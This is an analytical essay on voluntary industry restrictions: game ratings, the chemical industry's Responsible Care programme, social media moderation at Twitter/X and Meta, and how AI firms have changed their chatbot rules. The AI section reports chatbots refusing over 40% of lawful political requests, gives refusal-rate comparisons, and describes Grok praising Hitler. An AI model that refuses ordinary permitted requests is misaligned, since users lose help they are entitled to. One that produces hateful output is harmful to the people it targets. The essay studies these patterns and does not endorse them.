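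By then the industry was also preparing a common rating system. At Senate hearings in December 1993, Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl had warned game companies that Congress would act if they didn't create one themselves. In 1994 the industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which gives each game an age rating and describes its content. The labels made it easier for Nintendo to stop censoring games, since parents would now have a warning.

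Ratings are voluntary in the United States, but the console makers require them, and most large retailers won't sell an unrated game or one rated Adults Only. In 2005 players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The ratings board changed the game's rating from Mature to Adults Only, major chains stopped selling it, and the publisher produced a version without the scene.

Shops were slower to enforce the age limits. In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission sent teenagers into shops as a test, and 85% of them were able to buy a game rated Mature. About ten years later, only 13% could.

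In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors. Game companies had much less reason to fear legislation after that, but they kept their age ratings. Console makers and retailers still insisted on them, and the ratings didn't limit publishers much, because a Mature rating allows a great deal of violence and some sex. Steam, the largest store for PC games, doesn't require these ratings, and since 2018 it has sold pornographic games that no console maker would accept. PC and console publishers work under the same American laws, so the difference more likely comes from the stores' rules.

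### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's code had no gatekeeper to enforce it. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public also blamed other chemical companies. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that such codes tend to appear in industries the public considers dangerous or untrustworthy. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

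The programme contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and talking to neighbours. It required companies to keep reducing waste, but each company decided by how much and graded its own progress. The association could expel members that ignored the rules, but by the late 1990s it hadn't expelled any. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Competition law also limited how far the association could punish companies.

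King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether a code like this changed what companies did. They used the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. That period includes the years just before Responsible Care began.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is much more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then calculated how much pollution to expect from each plant per year, given its size and branch of the industry. A plant scored badly if it released more than that. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants given more weight.

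Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, presumably because they had more reputation to lose. Companies that polluted more than expected were also more likely to belong. From 1990 on, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about blaming the programme for it, but they found no evidence that the programme had improved its members' performance. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, but its faster progress after 1990 came from non-members.

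One possible explanation is that the programme gave polluters cover, because outsiders couldn't easily tell a company that had changed its practices from one that had only signed up. King and Lenox acknowledged other explanations. For example, members might have reported their pollution more honestly and so appeared dirtier than they were.

Later research supports the pessimistic reading. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for certain kinds of company being more likely to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. For comparison, pollution at all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year.

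Responsible Care nevertheless survived, and it seems to have done the industry some good. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how other companies' share prices moved in the five days after each of 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after that.

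The programme reduced this damage when the accident happened at a member's plant, and non-members' shares benefited as much as members'. Barnett and King suggest that plant tours and quick information after accidents reassured people. Investors may also have stopped thinking about Bhopal, though a test for this found no significant effect.

Responsible Care therefore lasted for a different reason from Hollywood's Code. It protected the industry's reputation while requiring so little that a company had hardly anything to gain by leaving. Competition is unlikely to wear down such a promise, but a company that keeps it doesn't show much restraint. The AI companies' 2023 commitments to the White House have a similar weakness, because they included no inspections or penalties.

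After the King and Lenox study, the association introduced outside inspectors and a system for disciplining members. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King praised these changes and wrote that newer research seemed to show a benefit. But the study he cited, on members' environmental management, came out in 2005, the year outside certification became compulsory, so it can provide little evidence of that rule's effect.

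Studies with later data are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. Inspections alone apparently don't help much if companies can still choose their own targets.

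King and Lenox thought that self-regulation had worked better in the American nuclear power industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. There were fewer power companies than chemical companies, and regulation limited how much they competed. The institute could also turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and once the commission ordered a shutdown.

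## Did social media firms keep up their voluntary moderation?

Unlike the nuclear industry, American social media companies had no regulator backing up their rules for most of their history. They moderated content mainly by choice, and have done so long enough to show whether voluntary restraint lasts. They had few rules before about 2016, added many by 2021, and have loosened or dropped some of them since 2022.

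### From few rules to many

In 2012 a Twitter manager in Britain called the company "the free speech wing of the free speech party." Twitter prohibited spam and threats early on, but it didn't ban sexual images posted without consent until March 2015. It adopted a full policy on hateful conduct that December. Facebook had longer rules but mostly waited for users to report posts that broke them.

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised the European Commission that they would review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. The Commission had outside groups report posts to check whether they did. In late 2016 the companies reviewed 40% of these reports within a day and removed 28% of the posts. By 2020 the figures were 90% and 71%.

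The companies also began to act against falsehoods. Facebook started paying outside fact-checkers in December 2016, a month after the US presidential election, and in 2020 it removed false claims about Covid-19 that it thought could cause physical harm. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump.

Moderation was expensive. Facebook had 4,500 people reviewing posts in spring 2017 and about 15,000 two years later. In 2019 Zuckerberg put the company's spending on moderation at $3.7 billion, more than Twitter's annual revenue, according to *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021). By mid-2020, of the hate speech Facebook removed, its software was finding 95% before any user reported it, up from 24% a couple of years earlier, according to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its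 platform doubled*.

The 95% is a share of what Facebook removed, and leaked documents suggest that it removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from 21 September 2022, five weeks before Elon Musk bought Twitter, and looked for the same tweets five months later. About 80% of the hateful ones were still online. After adjusting for other differences, hateful tweets were hardly more likely to have disappeared than ordinary ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely and adult content was 17 points more likely.

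Musk owned the company for most of those five months, so the previous managers weren't responsible for the whole result. But an earlier study of English tweets from 2020 had found that only 3.6% of hateful tweets were gone after a month. Even at its strictest, Twitter enforced its hate speech policy much less than the written rules suggested.

### Advertisers, newspapers and politicians

Advertisers could push platforms to moderate more by withdrawing their advertisements. In early 2017 *The Times* of London reported that advertisements for well-known brands were running on extremist YouTube videos. The British government and companies such as AT&T and Johnson & Johnson stopped advertising there. Google apologized, took advertising off many more videos and gave advertisers more control over where their advertisements appeared. That December, after further reports about disturbing videos involving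 children, YouTube said more than 10,000 people at Google would work on content that broke its rules.

The boycott doesn't seem to have cost Google much, since its parent company's revenue for the first quarter of 2017 was 22% higher than a year earlier. Advertisers mainly wanted to keep their brands away from extremist videos, so YouTube could often satisfy them by leaving a video up without advertisements.

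In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook as part of Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign against hate speech. The 100 largest of Facebook's more than eight million advertisers provided only about 6% of its revenue, and Zuckerberg told staff that the boycotters would return "soon enough." Revenue in the next quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. Yet in October Facebook banned Holocaust denial, though in 2018 Zuckerberg had defended allowing it. He said he had changed his mind because of rising antisemitic violence, but months of bad publicity probably made the decision easier.

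Politicians wanted more moderation too. Germany passed a law in 2017 that allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that systematically failed to remove illegal posts. The same year, American senators questioned Facebook, Google and Twitter about Russian propaganda. In Tech Policy Press' *Embracing expression at Meta requires changes that transcend politics*, a former member of Meta's content policy team says that people inside and outside the company used the pandemic, the unrest after George Floyd's murder and the 2020 election to push for more restrictions.

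Political pressure and public events explain the misinformation rules better than advertising does, because those rules closely followed elections and the pandemic. Advertisers had more influence over the rules on hate speech and extremism, but their boycotts seem to have worked more by embarrassing the firms than by reducing their sales.

### Why a platform would remove anything

A platform may have reason to moderate even if no advertiser complains. In the model of Liu and colleagues, users have extremeness scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. All users enjoy posting, and more extreme users enjoy it more. They also enjoy reading, but dislike posts more extreme than their own. The platform chooses a cut-off and removes every post above it. Users whose posts are removed leave, but if the platform removes too little, mild users may leave instead.

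A platform funded by advertising earns the same amount from each user, so it wants as many users as possible. Suppose reading is worth at most *v* = 0.32 to a user, and posting is worth *α* = 0.3 to the most extreme user and proportionally less to the others. If the platform removes nothing, the mildest 37% of users leave. Its best cut-off is √(2*v*) = 0.8, at which it loses the most extreme 20% but keeps everybody else.

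A platform funded by subscriptions needs users who will pay. With the same numbers, its best cut-off is √(2*v*/3), or about 0.46, so it gives up more than half of its possible users to offer the rest something worth paying for. But if posting matters more to users, say *α* = 0.5, this platform does best by removing nothing and charging a higher price to the most extreme third. The advertising platform would still choose a cut-off of 0.8.

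Advertising therefore makes a platform more likely to moderate, but subscription platforms that do moderate are stricter. Liu and colleagues compared this with the written policies of 103 real platforms. Only two didn't moderate, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Platforms that relied on advertising tended to have less restrictive policies. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the finding about which platforms moderate at all rests on only two that didn't.

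They also found that better detection software doesn't always benefit a platform funded by advertising. Such a platform may have had little reason to improve the technology it blames for its failure to remove content.

The model leaves out advertisers' distaste for particular content, so it can't explain the effects of a boycott. It also leaves out rival platforms that unhappy users could join. It doesn't apply directly to chatbots, whose conversations are mostly private.

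### Twitter under Musk

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, later renamed X, on 27 October 2022 and laid off about half the staff within days. In November the company stopped enforcing its policy on Covid-19 misinformation and began restoring suspended accounts. In December it disbanded the outside council that advised it on safety. According to Australia's online safety regulator, X cut 30% of its trust and safety staff worldwide, including 80% of the engineers.

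In *X under Musk's leadership* (2025), Hickey, Fessler and colleagues measured hate speech on X from January 2022 to June 2023. They collected English posts containing slurs from randomly chosen five-minute periods each day, then used Google's Perspective tool to discard those that probably weren't hostile. When they checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand, 91 were clearly harmful. For comparison, they collected posts containing common words such as "thing."

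The estimated number of hateful posts rose by about 50%, from an average of 2,179 a week before the sale to 3,246 after it, while ordinary posts increased by only 8%. Posts with transphobic slurs rose most, from about 115 a week to 418. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70% according to the paper's detailed results, but doubled according to its abstract. Likes on ordinary posts rose much less, though the paper gives two figures for the increase, 4% and 24%.

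The study shows that hate speech of this kind increased and stayed higher for months, but it doesn't show that Musk's cuts were the cause, and Hickey and colleagues don't claim that they were. The rise began shortly before the sale, perhaps because users already expected looser rules, and an American election took place within two weeks of the sale. The largest peak, in April 2023, came during a dispute over a beer advertisement with a transgender influencer, though the increase is still 44% without the peak week. The researchers didn't measure another platform over the same period, so they couldn't tell how much of the change was specific to X.

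Hickey and colleagues also counted only open abuse, most of it involving three slurs. Tonneau and colleagues used a much broader definition, covered eight languages, and estimated that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day shortly before the sale. X cut off Hickey and colleagues' access to its data during their study, which made it harder to find out what happened next.

Advertisers reacted more clearly than users. Twitter earned $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021. In July 2023, Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. That November, IBM, Apple, Disney and others suspended their advertising after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. He told departing advertisers, with an obscenity, that he didn't want their money.

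These figures can't show how much X lost by moderating less. The company had also laid off sales staff and sold verification badges to people who then impersonated brands, and Musk's own posts upset advertisers regardless of what other users wrote. But the loss was large, and Musk didn't restore the old rules to recover it, so an owner's convictions can weaken a restriction as well as maintain one.

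In March 2025 the research firm eMarketer forecast that X's advertising revenue would grow to $2.26 billion that year, its first increase since Elon Musk bought the company. One of the firm's analysts suggested that some companies were buying advertisements to avoid legal or financial trouble with Musk, who was by then working for President Trump.

### The end of the advertisers' alliance

Advertisers had meanwhile lost their main way of acting together, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which the World Federation of Advertisers founded in 2019. GARM brought advertisers, agencies and platforms together to define hate speech, terrorism and other kinds of content that no advertisement should support. Platforms could still carry such content, but the shared definitions made it easier for many advertisers to object to the same things.

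In July 2024, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee accused the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an initiative of the World Federation of Advertisers, of organizing illegal boycotts and trying to silence conservative voices. On 6 August, X sued the federation and several of its members under competition law. Two days later, the federation said it was closing GARM because the dispute had drained its limited resources. It denied breaking the law.

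GARM shut down before a court could decide whether it had done anything wrong. Any company could still stop advertising on its own, but the threat of lawsuits made a joint boycott riskier. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission allowed two of the largest advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge only on condition that they not coordinate boycotts of media over political content.

### Meta changes course

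On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would also moderate less. It would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and let users add notes to misleading posts instead. It would allow harsher remarks about immigration and gender. Its software would search only for illegal content and the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and Meta would act on most other violations only after someone reported them. Zuckerberg admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff," but said it would also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

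Meta's removals fell sharply. Facebook took action on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). The number had been 22.5 million in the second quarter of 2020. GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* reports that Meta's new rules permit statements such as "immigrants are criminals," according to company documents that an Australian inquiry examined.

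A fall in removals doesn't reveal how much hateful content people saw. Meta uses a second measure, prevalence, which estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of content, with small increases for harassment and for violent and graphic content. The violent content on Facebook is worth following for longer:

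| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to avoid mistaken removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

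These figures, from Meta's reports up to its latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), show violent content becoming about three times as common in 18 months. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the new procedures changed how reviewers labelled the samples used to measure prevalence. Some of the increase may therefore be due to the change in labelling, and outsiders can't tell how much.

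Prevalence is even less useful for judging the changes to the hate speech rules. Once Meta permits a remark, it no longer counts as a violation, however many people see it. A Meta spokesman told AFP's *Watchdog* (2026) that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. That could be true even if users saw far more posts that would have broken the old rules.

The spokesman was answering the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter moderation and had studied nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress. According to Social Media Today, violent threats rose from 1,800 in the six months before Meta's changes to 7,600 in the six months after, and hateful comments rose from 6,900 to 30,000. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the group identified these threats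 and hateful comments with an AI classifier that was about 79% accurate.

The classifier's mistakes are unlikely to explain a fourfold increase, since it made them in both periods. The timing is a bigger problem, because a new president took office early in the second period and Meta had begun recommending more political posts again. More angry people may therefore have been reading politicians' posts. The study supports the view that looser enforcement led to more abuse, but it can't separate the effect of Meta's rules from the effects of these other changes.

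### Which rules lasted

Neither company gave up its rules on child sexual abuse material or spam. Meta's apps sent more than 1.7 million reports of child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first quarter of 2025 and over 2.6 million in the fourth, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The increase may reflect more abuse as well as more effort to find it, but the reports show that Meta was still looking for it.

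A firm can keep a rule but enforce it less. X, formerly Twitter, told Australia's regulator that the share of child exploitation material it detected without a user's report fell from 90% to 75% in the three months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk had promised to defeat Twitter's "spam bots or die trying," but Hickey and colleagues found no reduction in accounts that appeared to be acting together and some signs of more bots. Engadget reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter, though removals also depend on how much spam people send.

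The law gives companies a strong reason to act against child abuse material, and hardly any user, advertiser or politician wants them to allow it. Spam is mostly legal, but it drives away users and has no political defenders. Rules against fraud are less secure, because scammers also buy advertisements. In late 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad, and says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025.

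Misinformation and some kinds of hate speech were different because a large political party came to regard the rules against them as unfair. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to limit what platforms could remove. Trump threatened in 2024 to imprison Zuckerberg for life if he interfered in the election. When a reporter asked whether Meta's moderation changes were a response to his threats, Trump said "probably." Zuckerberg said that the recent elections felt like a "cultural tipping point."

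Meta ended fact-checking only in the United States, which also suggests that politics mattered. In a report to the EU updated in June 2026, Meta (2026) said it was still considering whether to apply the January 2025 changes in the EU. It had many of the same competitors in Europe as in America, and could have saved money by dropping fact-checkers in both places. The main differences were in law and politics. However, Meta did apply its looser rules on hateful conduct worldwide.

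Competition explains Meta's decision poorly, because X, the rival that had already loosened its rules, was not taking Meta's customers. X had lost users and advertisers, and some of those users had moved to Threads, which Meta launched in 2023 partly as a friendlier alternative. X's survival may still have made loosening the rules seem less dangerous to Meta.

Meta made a profit of $62 billion in 2024, while its fact-checking programme had cost about $100 million from 2016 to 2022. Cost matters more in Twitter's case, because Musk's purchase had left the company with about $13 billion of debt and cutting staff saved money it badly needed. But restoring banned accounts saved very little, so cost can't be the whole explanation even there. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that Twitter could have prevented 80% of users' exposure to hate speech in English for about 1.3% of its annual revenue,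 which a company would spend if it considered the problem very important.

### Did the old rules remove too much?

Defenders of the retreat say the earlier rules led firms to remove too much lawful speech. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten posts it removed in December 2024, not counting large spam attacks, may not have broken any rule. It was removing millions of pieces of content a day, so this could have meant hundreds of thousands of daily mistakes. Liu and colleagues recount that in 2018 Facebook's software removed part of the Declaration of Independence as hate speech because it contained the phrase "merciless Indian savages."

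Other removals followed the rules correctly, but the rules were doubtful. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop, and its chief executive soon said this was wrong. A company that bans falsehoods has to decide what is false, sometimes before anyone can know. From February to May 2021 Facebook removed claims that Covid-19 was man-made, then stopped as the virus's origin became a subject of serious debate.

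FIRE, an American free speech group, welcomed Meta's recognition of these problems but wasn't sure that its plans would solve them. The former Meta employee in Tech Policy Press argued that the changes were not simply political, because Zuckerberg had defended free expression in a 2019 speech, before the pandemic. On this view, the strict years were the exception and Meta was returning to its earlier position.

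Meta's later figures only partly support the defence. The company said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. But in the third quarter about one in ten removals worldwide was still a mistake, which is close to the earlier estimate. The American and worldwide figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a company that removes far fewer posts will make fewer mistakes even if it judges each post no more accurately.

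Tonneau and colleagues think that companies could remove more hate speech and make fewer mistakes. The software they tested often misclassified tweets, partly because it didn't reliably distinguish hatred from ordinary swearing. It still ranked them well, with about half of the hateful tweets among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so a company could have people check those first and make the final decision. People would make mistakes too, since even trained labellers agreed only moderately about what was hateful. Better review also wouldn't resolve objections to the hate speech rule itself.

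### What European law still requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Platforms must explain their moderation decisions, allow appeals and let people report illegal content. The largest must also assess and reduce wider risks, including those to elections. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

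Other EU and national laws, not the Act itself, determine what content is illegal, and most false statements are legal. In the period covered by Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), EU countries' authorities sent Facebook 391 orders about hateful conduct and 407 about fraud, but none about misinformation.

Britain's Online Safety Act follows a similar principle for adults. The government dropped a plan to make large platforms deal with material that was legal but harmful to adults, but kept stricter duties to protect children. Since March 2025, platforms have had to assess the risk of illegal content and take it down quickly once they know about it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

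High fines don't guarantee enforcement. Germany's 2017 law was in force when Tonneau and colleagues collected their tweets, but they found no sign that hateful tweets were more likely to disappear in German than in other languages. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, a poor advertising database and researchers' access to data, not failure to remove hate speech. Later that month the US government barred entry to the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Act.

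### The addiction verdicts

American courts have also put pressure on platforms. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury had found against Meta the day before, in a case brought by the state. The Los Angeles jury's $6 million award is tiny for either company, but the case was a test for many similar suits.

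The young woman's case concerned how the companies had designed their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The focus on design matters because Section 230 covers users' posts, and it also limits what the verdict is likely to change. A company worried about such suits has a reason to check ages, send fewer notifications or stop videos from playing automatically, but not to restore its fact-checkers.

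Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) called Meta "a terrible company" but warned supporters of the verdicts to consider what they were cheering for. Design and content are hard to separate, since an endless feed is only compelling if it contains something people want to see. If courts hold platforms liable for the combination, the platforms may remove lawful posts to be safe.

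In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

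## Have AI firms loosened or tightened their restrictions?

AI firms have loosened some restrictions and tightened others since 2023. Their chatbots now discuss politics and other contentious subjects more freely, much as Meta and X now allow their users to. But the firms have become stricter with teenagers. Firms disagree about sexual content for adults. xAI advertised it, while OpenAI promised it and then changed its mind.

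### Political and offensive speech

In early 2024, chatbots regularly declined to take part in ordinary political arguments. When The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, asked six chatbots to write about contentious but lawful subjects, they refused more than 40% of the requests. They would often argue one side of a dispute but not the other.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the rulebook for its models, on 12 February 2025. The new version included the heading "No topic is off limits" and listed refusing to engage with controversial topics, along with hiding relevant facts, among the ways a model might wrongly push an agenda. In 2022 ChatGPT was already supposed to describe people's views on abortion, so the subjects weren't new, but OpenAI now counted a refusal to discuss them as an error. The same week, it removed many of the orange warnings that told users their messages might break its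 rules.

In April 2025 OpenAI also stopped treating mass persuasion as one of the severe dangers it tests for before releasing a model, and relied on its usage policies instead. Mass disinformation had been one of OpenAI's main worries about GPT-2. Users still may not run political campaigns with ChatGPT, so OpenAI loosened what the model may discuss much more than what customers may do with it.

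OpenAI also loosened its rules for images. DALL·E 2 had refused to draw public figures, but the image generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025 would draw any who hadn't opted out. But that October, OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after people used its Sora app to make insulting videos of him and his estate complained.

### Measuring refusals

A rulebook describes what a company wants its model to do, which may differ from what the model does. In April 2025 a pseudonymous developer published SpeechMap, a test that sends many models the same requests on politically sensitive subjects such as criticism of governments, civil rights and protest. Another AI model then classifies each reply as fully complying with the request, evading it or refusing it.

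xAI's Grok 3 fulfilled 96.2% of the requests, compared with an average of 71.3%. OpenAI's models had become less willing to answer political requests over time. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released two months after rewriting the Model Spec, was slightly more willing than its immediate predecessors but less willing than one of OpenAI's 2024 models. The AI judge makes mistakes, but they could explain this pattern only if they mainly involved OpenAI's newer models.

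Meta reported a clearer change that month, saying its Llama 4 models refused fewer than 2% of requests about debated political and social subjects, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. But in November 2025 Anthropic tested several companies' models on 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides, and Llama 4 refused 9% of them. Anthropic's own models refused 3% and 5%, and Grok 4 hardly any. Because Meta and Anthropic used different requests and counting methods, and each graded its own product, these percentages are useful only for comparing models within the same test.

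Google loosened its restrictions more slowly than OpenAI and Meta. In March 2025 TechCrunch found that Gemini still avoided many political questions and sometimes wouldn't name the current president, although rival chatbots would. Google faced the same rivals and government as they did, so neither can have forced companies to loosen their rules.

### Rivals, Washington or better software?

The timing is fairly consistent with political pressure. OpenAI published the new Model Spec about three weeks after Trump returned to office. His allies had long accused chatbots of left-wing bias, and in March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. OpenAI denied that it was trying to please the new administration, and it had promised a more customizable chatbot in February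 2023, when Joe Biden was president. But that promise also followed complaints from conservatives.

Trump's order on "woke AI" came on 23 July 2025, months after OpenAI and Meta made their changes, so it can't have caused them. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites as a failure a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Gemini had done. The neutrality requirement doesn't explain a fall in refusals well, because a chatbot that declined to praise either Biden or Trump would be neutral. The order also applies only to federal purchases, though few companies would want to maintain a separate model for the government.

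The US government did not punish offensive output at the time. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Six days later the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Competition probably mattered too. When xAI launched Grok in November 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions" that other chatbots rejected. Meta evidently took notice, because in 2025 it boasted that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean about as rarely as Grok did. But Grok had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so OpenAI wasn't losing its market to a less restricted rival. Grok's main effect may have been to give critics a point of comparison, since a refusal by ChatGPT looks more like a political choice when another company's chatbot answers the same question.

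Better training methods can also reduce refusals without any change of policy. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a method called safe completions. Earlier models had mostly learned to judge the request and either comply or refuse. The new method judges the answer instead, so a model asked how much energy it takes to light a firework can explain the general principle and leave out the details that would help someone build a bomb. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says the model was trained to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, which makes it easier to allow other users more.

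These methods help most with questions about chemistry or computer security, where the same information has good and bad uses. They don't explain why a company would decide that its chatbot may argue against transgender women competing in women's sport. SpeechMap's results also count against the technical explanation, since OpenAI's models became less willing to answer political requests while the company's software was improving. For political speech, a change of policy is the better explanation, and the politics of early 2025 probably affected its timing.

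### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI several times considered lifting its ban on adult content. In the first Model Spec, in May 2024, it said it was exploring whether to allow such material in age-appropriate contexts. The February 2025 version permitted erotica in creative writing and a few other settings. In April 2025 TechCrunch got ChatGPT to write graphic sex scenes for accounts registered to minors. OpenAI called this a bug and said it was fixing it.

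In August 2025, an interviewer asked Altman to name a decision that had been good for the world but bad for winning. He answered that OpenAI hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. xAI had released a very similar avatar the month before.

Two months later, on 14 October, Altman announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive out of concern for users' mental health but could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases," according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. He presented the change as part of a principle of treating adults like adults.

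OpenAI had some evidence for the claim about mental health. It had just retrained GPT-5, and OpenAI published scores for the versions of 15 August and 3 October on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. A score of 1 means that no reply broke the company's rules:

| Kind of conversation | 15 August 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
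| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Sexual exploitation | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Hate without violence | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| Threatening hate | 0.780 | 0.791 |

OpenAI was tightening some restrictions just as its chief executive promised to loosen another. The improvement on mental health is very large, though OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test. The figures for hate also suggest that the new freedom to discuss politics didn't extend to abuse.

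OpenAI postponed adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the feature again to concentrate on more important work, according to Android Authority. On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely, and OpenAI confirmed the decision. Much of the detail about the reasons comes from the newspaper's anonymous sources.

Engineers had trouble making the feature work. OpenAI had trained its models for years to avoid sexual content, and reliably reversing this was harder than expected. When the engineers trained models on data that included sexual content, the models also wrote scenes of bestiality and incest that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI had said in 2021 that it couldn't reliably separate acceptable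 from harmful adult content, and these later problems make that explanation somewhat more credible.

OpenAI's advisers unanimously opposed adult mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The company had set up the group, its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, in the same month that Altman announced the feature. Its members feared that users would become unhealthily attached to the chatbot, and one warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach." The company was then facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, including the Raine family's, and that same week it had listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

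Some employees couldn't see what erotica had to do with building AI that benefits humanity. A senior employee left over the issue and told the *Financial Times* that AI shouldn't replace friends or family.

Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside." Smaller companies already sold sexual chatbots, and OpenAI was trying to win business customers. According to Engadget, the scandal over Grok's fake nudes in January had made investors more nervous. The trouble it caused Grok's maker showed how damaging such a scandal could be, which gave rivals a reason to keep their restrictions. In the invented example of two competing firms, by contrast, a rival that drops a restriction gives the other a reason to follow.

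The age check was perhaps the most practical obstacle. OpenAI doesn't ask everyone for identification but estimates users' ages from their behaviour, such as when they use ChatGPT and what they talk about. The Decoder reports that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week. At that rate, it would have classed some 12 million minors as adults. If even 1% of them had asked for erotica, that would be 120,000 children a week.

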